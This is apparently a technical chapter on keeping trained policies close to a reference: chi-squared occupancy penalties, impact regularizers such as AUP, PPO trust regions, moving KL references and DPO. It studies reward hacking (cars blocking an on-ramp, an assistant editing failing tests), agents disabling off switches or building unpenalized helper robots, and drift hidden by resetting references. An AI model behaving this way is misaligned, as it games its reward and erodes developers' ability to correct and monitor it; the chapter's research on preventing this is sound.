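Because χ² averages the ratio μ/μ₀ rather than its logarithm, it rises much faster than the KL divergence when a policy starts to visit states that the reference rarely visits. If the reference spends one millionth of its time in a dangerous state and the new policy spends 1%, the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, but χ² is about 100.

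This makes χ² a better guard against rare disasters. If the reference policy spends a share e of its time in some state and the trained policy spends a share p, then

(p − e)² ≤ χ² · e · (1 − e).

A χ² limit of 1.72 ensures that the KL divergence is at most 1 nat. It also ensures that the trained policy spends at most 0.13% of its time in a state where the reference policy spends one millionth of its time. A KL limit of 1 nat alone would allow up to 9.5%.

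### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

A fall in true reward during training doesn't by itself show reward hacking, because the reward used for training may have been a bad choice from the start. An extreme example is the negative of the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy (their reference policy) visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

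One of their examples is a simulated highway where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The trained cars learned to stop on the on-ramp and block it, which let highway traffic flow freely. Average speed rose, but the cars stuck behind them never reached their destination.

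The definition allows the proxy to be very wrong in states that the base policy never visits, which suits both hand-written and learned rewards. If a reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 10% of the true reward's variance there, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is at least 0.9. The definition is also lenient. A policy that achieves only a small part of the available improvement doesn't count as hacking, and if the base policy is poor, a policy can perform badly and still not count.

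### A lower bound on true reward

The correlation leads to a guarantee. Measure each reward in units of its standard deviation under the base policy. Let P be the trained policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, and T its gain in true reward. Then

T ≥ [ P − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ] / r.

The designer can measure P. The factor 1 − r² is the share of the proxy's variance that the true reward does not explain, and χ² measures how much the policy's visits differ from the base policy's. Dividing by r converts proxy units to true-reward units.

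To prove the bound, we subtract r times the true reward from the proxy, with both in standard units and centred on zero. Under the base policy, this error has mean zero and standard deviation √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in the occupancy measure can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So P − rT is at most √(1 − r²) · √χ², and rearranging gives the bound.

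Suppose r = 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations, with a χ² of 4. The true reward has risen by at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.7 but χ² to 9, the bound drops to −0.125, so the true reward may be lower than the base policy's.

Dividing by r may seem to favour weak proxies, but it doesn't. P can never exceed √χ², so the best possible guarantee is

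√χ² · (1 − √(1 − r²)) / r.

This is 0.5 · √χ² at r = 0.8 but only 0.15 · √χ² at r = 0.3. With the weaker proxy, the guarantee is positive only if P is more than 95% of its maximum, which leaves almost no room for changes in behaviour that the proxy does not reward.

The bound suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus λ · √χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. The penalty is zero for the base policy, so the exact optimum is never worse than the base policy in true reward, though it may not be better. For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy would improve both the proxy and true rewards, but the bound doesn't guarantee an improvement for any policy.

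The guarantee also has conditions. The policy must never take an action that the base policy never takes in the same state. Both rewards need finite variance under the base policy, which rules out the heaviest-tailed errors. Someone also has to know r, which requires knowing something about the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the exact worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation:

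T ≥ r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²).

In the first example above, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to 0.41. The improvement comes from subtracting P² from χ², because not all movement that shows up as proxy reward is suspect.

### Results in five environments

To train with this penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues use a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the current policy's states and actions from the base policy's. They compute the penalty from its output, which estimates the logarithm of μ/μ₀. They call the algorithm Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). Odds ratio preference optimization, an unrelated method for training on preferences, has the same abbreviation.

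Besides the insulin and traffic simulations, the experiments included a pandemic simulation in which the policy sets the lockdown level and the proxy omits political costs. In a small gridworld (an environment laid out as a grid of squares), a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered. The last test used RLHF to train a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy, and a model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward.

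The table shows median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. For each kind of penalty, it uses the strength that gave the best result. The occupancy column gives the better of two versions, one comparing states and actions and the other comparing only states.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
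| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, true reward collapsed in every environment. In the glucose simulation, no policy trained with a KL penalty on actions beat the base policy, while the occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the occupancy penalty closed only 16% of that gap, so staying near a mediocre base policy can limit improvement. In the tomato environment, the penalized policy did better than the one trained on the true reward, so the last column isn't a strict upper limit.

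The researchers chose the best penalty strengths using the true reward, which a designer could not do in practice, and the results depend heavily on that choice. In the glucose simulation, policies trained with a χ² penalty on states and actions scored −164.0 when the penalty was 20 times weaker than the best setting and −113.3 when it was five times stronger, both worse than the base policy. In theory, the stronger penalty should have been safe for any proxy positively correlated with the true reward, so approximate training probably caused the poor result.

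In their follow-up, Liu and colleagues point to the discriminator, which received only a few updates per round in the original code. Some policies still visited states and actions that the base policy never visits, and training the discriminator longer greatly reduced such visits. Their worst-case objective gave better worst-case returns than the original method. They chose r by worst-case return instead of by the true reward, with values ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, and they acknowledge that no principled way to choose r exists yet.

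In RLHF, when a model writes one response to a prompt, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy because nothing happens between the response and the reward. The two are also equivalent if each token counts as an action and the measure is KL, since every different sequence of tokens produces a different text. The RLHF results therefore compare only χ² with KL. Five of the nine penalty strengths beat the base policy with χ², compared with two with KL. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4o-mini, the best χ² policy had a median win rate of 52.8% against the base policy, and the best KL policy had 51.5%. The more important difference was in the worst run, which won 52.0% of comparisons with χ² and only 11.9% with KL.

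When a language model uses tools or talks with someone over many turns, outcomes depend not only on its actions but also on how the environment responds, which the model's own probabilities don't capture. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy penalties to matter most in these settings, but they did not test such agents.

### Impact regularizers and lost options

An occupancy penalty still needs a reference policy that the designers can run in the environment. Impact regularizers replace it with a baseline state s′, meaning the state that the world would be in by default. At each step the agent receives

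R(s, a) − β · d(s_next ; s′),

where s_next is the state after the action, d measures its deviation from the baseline, and β sets the price of impact. Designers hope that such a penalty will catch side effects that nobody thought to list. If a robot's task is to carry a box across a room, for instance, the reward may not mention the vases in its way.

A simple measure of deviation is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But this makes breaking one vase as bad as breaking a hundred, since the agent can't undo either. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead count how many states the agent has put out of reach:

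d(s ; s′) = (1/N) · Σ max( Reach(s′, x) − Reach(s, x), 0 ).

The sum runs over all N states x. Reach(s, x) is the probability of getting from s to x under the best policy for doing so, or a discounted version that also accounts for travel time.

Suppose a robot can stand on any of ten squares in a room with two vases, each intact or broken. There are 10 × 4 = 40 states. The robot can reach all 40 while both vases are intact, 20 after it breaks one, and 10 after it breaks both. The penalty for breaking the first vase is therefore 20/40 = 0.5, and breaking the second adds 10/40 = 0.25.

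Now let each step cost one point. The robot has three routes to its goal:

| Route | Steps | Vases broken | Total cost at β = 3 | Total cost at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 2 | 6.25 | 11.5 |
| Medium | 6 | 1 | 7.5 | 11 |
| Long | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

At β = 3 the robot takes the short route and breaks both vases, while at β = 10 it takes the long route. If something blocks the long route, the robot at β = 10 still spares one vase. A penalty based only on whether the robot can return to the starting state would give it no reason to spare that vase.

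### Attainable utility preservation

People care about some states far more than others, and counting every pair of states is impractical in large environments. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) tracks goals instead of states. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect on that auxiliary goal after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing:

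Penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |.

The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where Scale(s) is the sum of Qᵢ(s, nothing), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. The reasoning is that breaking equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers really have in mind. An agent that stays able to pursue random goals should therefore stay able to pursue the right one after the designers correct its reward. In small gridworlds, five random auxiliary rewards were enough.

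AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that keeps running can achieve more of almost any goal, for the same reason that survival helps with most goals in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem. Disabling the switch puts no state out of reach, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues that compared the agent with one that had never acted, agents penalized only for losses mostly disabled the switch, while those penalized for every change left it alone. But penalizing every change also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

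### The choice of baseline

The starting state is the simplest baseline, but the world also changes without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. Once the person eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state. With this baseline, agents given either a relative reachability or an attainable utility penalty took the sushi off the belt, a failure called interference.

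An inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But a different failure, called offsetting, appeared in a second gridworld, where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. With most versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

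A stepwise inaction baseline compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for that step. Each change then counts only once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. This baseline avoided both failures in the tests.

A one-step comparison can still miss delayed harm. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Researchers handle this with rollouts, which simulate the agent doing nothing for some time after the action and compare the result with what happens if it does nothing instead of acting. Turner gives an example in which the agent can disable an off switch at either of its first two steps. A one-step comparison gives disabling it at the first step a penalty of only 1, since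 the agent could still disable it a step later. A comparison with being shut down would give a penalty of 250, at the discount factor of 0.996 used in the experiments.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that rollouts don't fully solve the problem. To go to a shop, an agent must open its front door. If it leaves the door open, wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whatever it does next. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. The paper therefore recommends returning to a baseline that runs from the beginning of the task.

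That baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, but it also led agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Both actions bring the world closer to what it would have been without the agent. No baseline can distinguish closing the door, which undoes an accident, from returning the vase, which undoes the task, without information about what the designers wanted. One remedy is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe, not only at the moment of rescue.

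The same paper gives a formal test for interference. The task reward is set to zero, and the agent has a reason to interfere if any policy then earns more from the impact term than the baseline policy does. The researchers propose rewarding the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, but only tasks that would also have been possible by default. They prove that this reward passes the test in environments without randomness.

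Turner compared variants of AUP in five gridworlds, each designed to expose one kind of side effect. "Yes" means the agent caused the side effect.

| Agent | Wedges a crate in a corner | Bumps into a person | Disables the off switch | Puts the vase back | Stops a delivery to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Starting-state baseline | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
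| Inaction baseline | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stepwise baseline, losses only | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Stepwise baseline, one-step comparison | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Stepwise baseline, all changes, with rollouts | No | No | No | No | No |

Every variant prevented the first two side effects, so the basic idea seems robust in these simple worlds. The other three side effects depended on details of the penalty, and two of them occurred only when the penalty was badly chosen.

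### Results in SafeLife

Gridworlds have few states and usually one obvious way to go wrong. SafeLife is a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells live, die and spread. An agent walks through a large grid, creating or destroying cells for reward, and can disturb a fragile pattern just by coming near it. The environment has billions of states, and the agent sees only a 25-by-25 window of squares.

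Turner trained AUP agents with a single auxiliary reward, which came from a network that compressed each observation to one number. Nobody chose this reward to reflect the designers' wishes. Turner compared these agents with one trained by PPO on the task reward alone. The task reward ignores green cells, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent changed them compared with how they would have developed on their own.

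| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | 28% | Slightly higher than PPO's |
| Create cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower than PPO's |
| Create cells, with random growth of other cells | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar to PPO's |

Surprisingly, even one arbitrary goal helped. Turner suspects this is because destroying patterns makes many different goals harder. With a simpler penalty on any change from the starting state, the agent caused fewer side effects on two of the static tasks but earned less reward. When other cells grew at random, this agent wandered and usually earned nothing, because the world kept changing whatever it did.

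These results are averages, mostly from agents playing the levels they had trained on. They show a substantial reduction in ordinary damage, but AUP has no limit on expected harm like the quantilizer's, and an agent that causes 28% as many side effects might still cause the worst one.

### Scale, cost and other agents

The size of the penalty is as hard to choose here as in other anchored methods. In Turner's gridworlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, so the agent could no longer attain any auxiliary goal. The penalty for that step equalled its weight, λ, which left a reward of 1 − λ, and no agent with λ above 1 finished its task. Turner suggests starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful, which assumes that the agent becomes useful before it becomes dangerous. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*,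 instead raise the penalty after each observed violation and lower it after safe actions. This controls the long-run rate of violations but requires someone to notice them.

These penalties are also hard to compute. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, and most of the experiments used a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that existing impact measures suit only simple settings such as gridworlds, because advanced agents work in open-ended environments that they can't fully observe. SafeLife partly answers this objection, since its agents saw only part of a large world, but it is still a game with fixed rules and an action that reliably does nothing.

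An agent might also act through another agent, for example by building a second robot that has no impact penalty. Under a stepwise baseline, whatever that robot does later is part of the default future, like the wind through the open door. The first agent is penalized only for the effects that its rollouts predict when it builds the robot, and in Turner's gridworlds the rollouts ended at step nine. A baseline that runs from the beginning works better here, because without the first agent the second robot would never have existed.

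Even then, the penalty measures what the first agent can achieve. If the second robot gains a great deal of power but keeps the first agent's abilities at their usual level, AUP may penalize it very little, and longer rollouts would not help. Designers could instead measure what people can still achieve, but that requires a model of people's abilities and goals, which AUP was meant to do without. For now, the more practical safeguard is to keep the agent from building or starting other agents.

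### What the designers have to trust

An occupancy penalty relies on a policy that visits an acceptable range of states, where the proxy must correlate with the true reward. The policy doesn't have to be very good at the task. An impact regularizer relies on a baseline state and a way to predict it. The baseline doesn't have to be good either, since Krakovna and colleagues describe it as what happens by default, which can include bad outcomes that the agent did not cause.

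Suppose an AI system takes over the work of a team of system administrators. If it deletes a live database, an occupancy penalty should be large because the administrators rarely left their systems in that state, and an impact regularizer's penalty should be large because many future tasks need the data. The two differ if a disk is filling up and the service will crash unless someone clears space. An occupancy penalty favours clearing it, because the administrators' systems rarely crashed. An impact regularizer with a do-nothing baseline doesn't penalize the crash, because it would also happen if the system did nothing. The impact regularizer does better if the administrators had a habit of giving themselves more access than they needed. An occupancy penalty would tolerate the same habit in the AI system, while AUP would penalize it as a gain in ability.

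Doing nothing is also not always harmless. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent driving on a winding road will crash at the next bend if it stops steering. If the penalty measures impact relative to that crash, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee over the seats. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but that is a driving policy, which someone has to write and trust.

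## Trust regions and references that move during training

A trust region limits how far one training update may move the policy. Like a stepwise baseline, it resets after each update, so the next one is measured from the new policy.

### Why training limits each update

Reinforcement learning improves a policy using samples that the policy produced. The samples show which actions did better than average in the situations the policy reached. After a large change, the policy reaches other situations, and the samples contain little information about them.

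Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how large a change is safe. Write η(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π. Using samples from π, their method (TRPO) predicts the reward of a new policy π′ as if π′ visited each state as often as π did. Call this prediction L(π′). They prove that

η(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C · KL_max, with C = 4 · A_max · γ / (1 − γ)².

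KL_max is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. A_max is the largest advantage, the most by which any action does better or worse than the policy's average, and γ is the discount factor. For the old policy, the divergence is zero and the prediction is exact, so the right-hand side equals its actual reward. An update that maximizes the right-hand side therefore can't lower the expected reward.

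The penalty in this guarantee is too large to use directly. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 39,600. An update of 0.005 nats in every state therefore incurs a penalty of 198, while the prediction can rise by at most 10. TRPO instead maximizes L subject to a fixed limit on the average divergence per update, so the strict proof no longer applies. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) shows that the limit still bounds how much such a step can reduce performance.

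In alignment terms, η is the proxy reward. Even the exact theorem guarantees only that the proxy won't fall, and it guarantees nothing about the true reward.

### Clipping in PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the KL limit with a simpler rule. For each sampled action, let ρ be its probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

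min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

The clip function moves any value outside the range to the nearest end of it, and a common choice of ε is 0.2. If an action with probability 0.10 did better than average, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and then stays flat. If the action did worse than average, the objective rises as the probability falls to 0.08 and then stays flat. This removes the incentive to go further, but the probability can still pass 0.12. The same network sets the probabilities of all actions, so changes that favour other actions can also raise this one.

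"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" reports tests of PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best KL penalty on each update averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, because in one task the policy ended up far worse than random. These scores measure the reward used in training, so they are evidence that clipping makes optimization reliable.

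A probability ratio is an awkward measure of policy change for language models, which choose among many thousands of tokens. Raising a token's probability from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000 far exceeds PPO's limit, although hardly any probability has moved. Raising it from 50% to 59% moves far more probability but stays within the limit. Lambert describes a 2026 method that instead limits an estimate of the total variation between the two policies. He also notes that developers of AI agents now worry most about drift from the policy that generated the samples. An agent's task can take so long that the model has changed by the time training uses the result.

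### Speed and destination

If two policies each output a number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are a distance m apart, the KL divergence between them is m²/2. An update that moves the mean by 0.1 therefore gives a KL divergence of 0.005 nats, a quarter of what Schulman and colleagues measured for PPO's first update on a simulated hopping robot. After 100 such updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by 10 and the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point is 50 nats.

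| Updates | Sum of the divergences per update (nats) | Divergence from the start, constant direction | Average divergence from the start, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 5 |

At 50 nats, the starting policy would produce a number as high as the new policy's average about once in 10²³ draws. Updates keep moving the policy in the same direction when the same change, such as longer answers, keeps raising the reward. In Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs, divergence grew with roughly the square of the number of steps, which matches the constant-direction column.

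PPO's clipping allows the same kind of growth. At a factor of 1.2 per update, a token can go from a probability of one in a million to near certainty in 76 updates. Small steps therefore limit how fast a policy changes, but not how far it can eventually move. The limit is still useful if someone monitors training. In the example, a developer who checks the model every ten updates knows that it has moved at most 0.5 nats since the last check, and can stop the run.

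The effect of a KL penalty depends on which policy training measures distance from. One version of PPO halves or doubles the penalty to keep the size of each update near a target. Lambert explains that the controller Ziegler's team used works on the same principle, changing the penalty coefficient β by at most 2% at a time. But it measured distance from the original model, so it limited the total change over training.

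### References that move

A KL penalty becomes more like a trust region if its reference moves. *Scaling Up RL*, an NVIDIA report (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), describes a long training run with a moving reference on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. Liu and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimizer's memory of past updates. According to the report, ProRL, another 2025 method with periodic resets, solved the performance problem that had led others to drop the penalty.

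The NVIDIA team reset the reference because a fixed one penalizes useful changes along with harmful ones, and because the penalty may come to dominate training as the policy moves away from the reference. When the team extended the first stage without a reset, scores on programming problems dropped sharply, but they kept improving after a reset. Over the whole run, scores rose by about 15% on mathematics, 14% on coding and 55% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format. The resets also coincided with new data, changed rewards and other settings, so these results can't show how much the moving reference contributed.

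*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also updates the reference periodically. Its method beat DAPO, a well-known recipe without a KL penalty, by up to 6 percentage points on competition mathematics, but it also changed the training loss.

The cost of a reset follows from the formula for the penalized optimum. If training converges, the first stage gives π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β). With π₁ as the new reference, the second gives

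π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) = π₀ · exp(2r/β).

After k stages, the policy is the one that a single run would reach with a penalty of β/k. Take the coding assistant that edits a failing test 10% of the time at first and earns one extra point for doing so. With β = 1 throughout, the stages go as follows:

| Stages completed | Probability of editing the test | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) |
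|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 99.96% | 0.0003 | 2.30 |

A developer who logs only the divergence from the latest reference never sees more than 0.12 nats, and sees almost none once the assistant edits nearly every test. Each reset starts a new KL budget, so the limits on rare behaviour then apply relative to the latest reference, with any bad habits it has acquired.

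NVIDIA's run had little of this protection to lose because its β was only 0.0001. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy under that penalty can make a response up to exp(10,000) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The penalty's practical role was to keep training stable and outputs varied.

Some methods use a moving average as the reference, blending in a small share of the current policy's parameters after each update. Suppose that share is 10% and the bell-curve policy keeps moving by 0.1 per update. The reference eventually trails the policy by one unit, so the measured divergence stays at 0.5 nats however far the policy moves. Keeping the original model and logging the divergence from it would reveal the drift, but would require running one more model.

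### Penalties that do not pull

A training log can also show the correct divergence from a fixed reference while the penalty does nothing. No program can sum over every possible response, so training code estimates KL divergence from the tokens the model has sampled. Two common estimates for a token are

k₁ = ln(π/π₀) and k₃ = π₀/π − 1 + ln(π/π₀).

Both have the right average. The code can subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. With k₁ in the loss, the reference drops out, because π₀ doesn't depend on the parameters being trained. The average gradient is then

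Σ π · ∇ ln π = ∇ Σ π = ∇ 1 = 0.

On average, this penalty exerts no pull towards the reference, whatever the value of β.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested the combinations by training models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics:

| Estimate | Where the code puts it | Average pull towards the reference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k₁ | Loss | None | Often unstable |
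| k₃ | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k₃ | Loss, as in GRPO | Biased | Stable |

With β = 0.05, the Qwen model scored 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training task when k₁ was in the reward than with GRPO's version. The Llama model's gains were 16% and 4%. When training lagged well behind sampling, both stable versions also prevented the instability that appeared without a penalty.

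In their analysis of KL implementations, Liu and colleagues prove that a third estimate, half the square of k₁, gives the correct pull when it is used in the loss and the samples come from the current policy. They also show that GRPO's pull can become extreme on responses that have become rarer. If a response is a thousand times less likely under the current policy than under the reference, the exact pull is 6.9 and GRPO's is 999.

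### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning may be conservative even with no reference in its objective. It usually learns from the current policy's own samples (on-policy), so it can reinforce only responses that the policy produces. SFT, by contrast, can pull a model towards text it would almost never have written.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. The SFT runs for mathematics and chemistry used correct answers from stronger models. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on unrelated tests barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most steeply after training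 on mathematics.

Lambert cites this study for the close link between divergence and forgetting, but the R² of 0.96 comes from a small image classifier. For the language models, it was 0.71.

The classifier could label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so many different policies were fully correct. When the training labels were as close as possible to the original network's predictions, the network forgot even less with SFT than with reinforcement learning. This suggests that on-policy training helps because it leads to a solution close to the original network, which other methods can also reach.

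Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that keeping only the correct samples from a policy gives the always-correct distribution closest to it. This is the filtered reference that a KL penalty approaches as β goes to zero. If each update fits the policy fully to these samples, training ends at the closest always-correct policy. The proof needs conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

Ordinary gradient ascent comes near this result but loses variety among the correct answers. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 40% and 10%, and a wrong one with 50%. Filtering out the wrong answer would leave the correct ones at 80% and 20%. Gradient ascent on the answers' scores (the numbers a network converts into probabilities) at first raises the common answer's score four times as fast as the rare one's. When only 1% of answers are wrong, the common answer makes up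 about 97% of the correct ones. The policy is then 0.76 nats from where it started, compared with 0.64 for the closest policy of equal accuracy.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty made little difference to how much the models forgot, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. But one result fits the proof poorly. Models trained on correct samples from their own starting policy forgot considerably more than those trained with reinforcement learning, even though these samples come from the filtered reference. Generating new samples at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced the forgetting.

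Learning rate may explain part of this. Chen and colleagues found that training on the model's own samples at a tenth of the default rate caused less forgetting but also less improvement on the new task, even with five times as many passes. In *RL's Razor*, the two methods used overlapping ranges of learning rates, so smaller steps alone are unlikely to explain reinforcement learning's advantage. The classifier experiment covered 15 learning rates and included models saved partway through training, and forgetting still followed a single curve against KL divergence. So a lower rate or stopping earlier seems to reduce forgetting by keeping the model closer to where it started.

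Small changes to a model's parameters are weaker evidence of conservatism. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) found that the size of the total change after training on mathematics was 6.5 for SFT and 0.78 for reinforcement learning. But in the classifier experiment, measures of parameter change predicted forgetting poorly, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.58.

Reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT also has exceptions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model fine-tuned on a larger Qwen model's answers beat the reinforcement learning models on a hard science test outside its training task. A Gemma model fine-tuned on the same answers forgot much more, which suggests that SFT does less damage when the teacher resembles the student.

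### Closeness on the task and safety elsewhere

These experiments mostly measure abilities. The test nearest to safety in *RL's Razor* is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Chen and colleagues included two sets of safety prompts, but their main measure averages these with other tasks, so it could hide a decline in safety. A small divergence on mathematics problems also does not limit what a model does with other prompts. Any link between divergence on one set of prompts and behavior on others is an empirical regularity, which researchers have tested on models of moderate size.

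The rewards in these experiments were also mostly accurate. With a flawed reward, the closest high-scoring policy may be bad. If the coding assistant repairs the program in 20% of attempts and edits the test in 10%, the closest policy that always passes edits the test a third of the time. If the bug is too hard to repair, that policy edits the test every time. The run by Ziegler's team was also on-policy, and it ended in gibberish.

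On-policy training gives some protection against very rare behaviour, because a reward can't reinforce a response that the model never samples. That protection weakens as runs grow. Under NVIDIA's standard settings, the model produced 4,096 responses per step, 16 for each of 256 prompts. At that rate, a behaviour that the model shows once in a million responses would turn up about once every 244 steps, and a flawed reward could then begin to reinforce it.

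## Preference training without a reference model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns offline from a fixed set of comparisons, so it lacks the protection of on-policy training and relies instead on a reference policy in its loss. Several offline methods introduced in 2024 drop the reference policy too, and some have beaten DPO on chat benchmarks. Dropping it has worked much less well online, where the policy generates new responses during training and a reward model scores them.

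### How the reference works in DPO

Each training example has a prompt, a response w that people preferred and a response l that they rejected. Write

Δ = ln π(w) − ln π(l)

for the trained policy's margin between them, and Δ₀ for the reference's margin. DPO minimizes the average of

−ln σ( β · (Δ − Δ₀) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Each preference pair's effect on the policy is proportional to a weight, σ(β · (Δ₀ − Δ)), where Δ is the policy's log-probability margin for the preferred response w over the rejected one, and Δ₀ is the reference model's margin. Training normally starts from a copy of the reference, so Δ = Δ₀ and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls as the policy comes to favour w more than the reference did. Without Δ₀, and with β = 1, a pair would start with a weight of 0.95 if the model's margin were −3 and 0.05 if it were +3. The reference therefore gives each pair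 its own target, an improvement on its starting margin.

This target is too easy for some pairs. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a pair with a reference margin of −3 and a current margin of −1. The policy still favours the rejected response, but at β = 1 the pair's weight has already dropped to 0.12, compared with 0.73 without the reference. On UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 comparisons scored by GPT-4, even a reference trained with SimPO favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs. Yuan and colleagues keep the reference but set the reference margin to zero wherever it is negative, which improved chat benchmark scores by an average of 41% relative to DPO.

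Subtracting the reference model's log probabilities also removes most of the effect of length. A response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. At an average of −1 nat per token, a 200-token response has a log probability of −200 and a 300-token response has one of −300, whatever their quality. The reference model's log probabilities fall with length in nearly the same way.

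### What SimPO and ORPO use instead

A deployed model generates text from its own probabilities, without a reference model. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that in almost half of the training pairs DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the trained model still gave the rejected response a higher average log probability per token than the preferred one.

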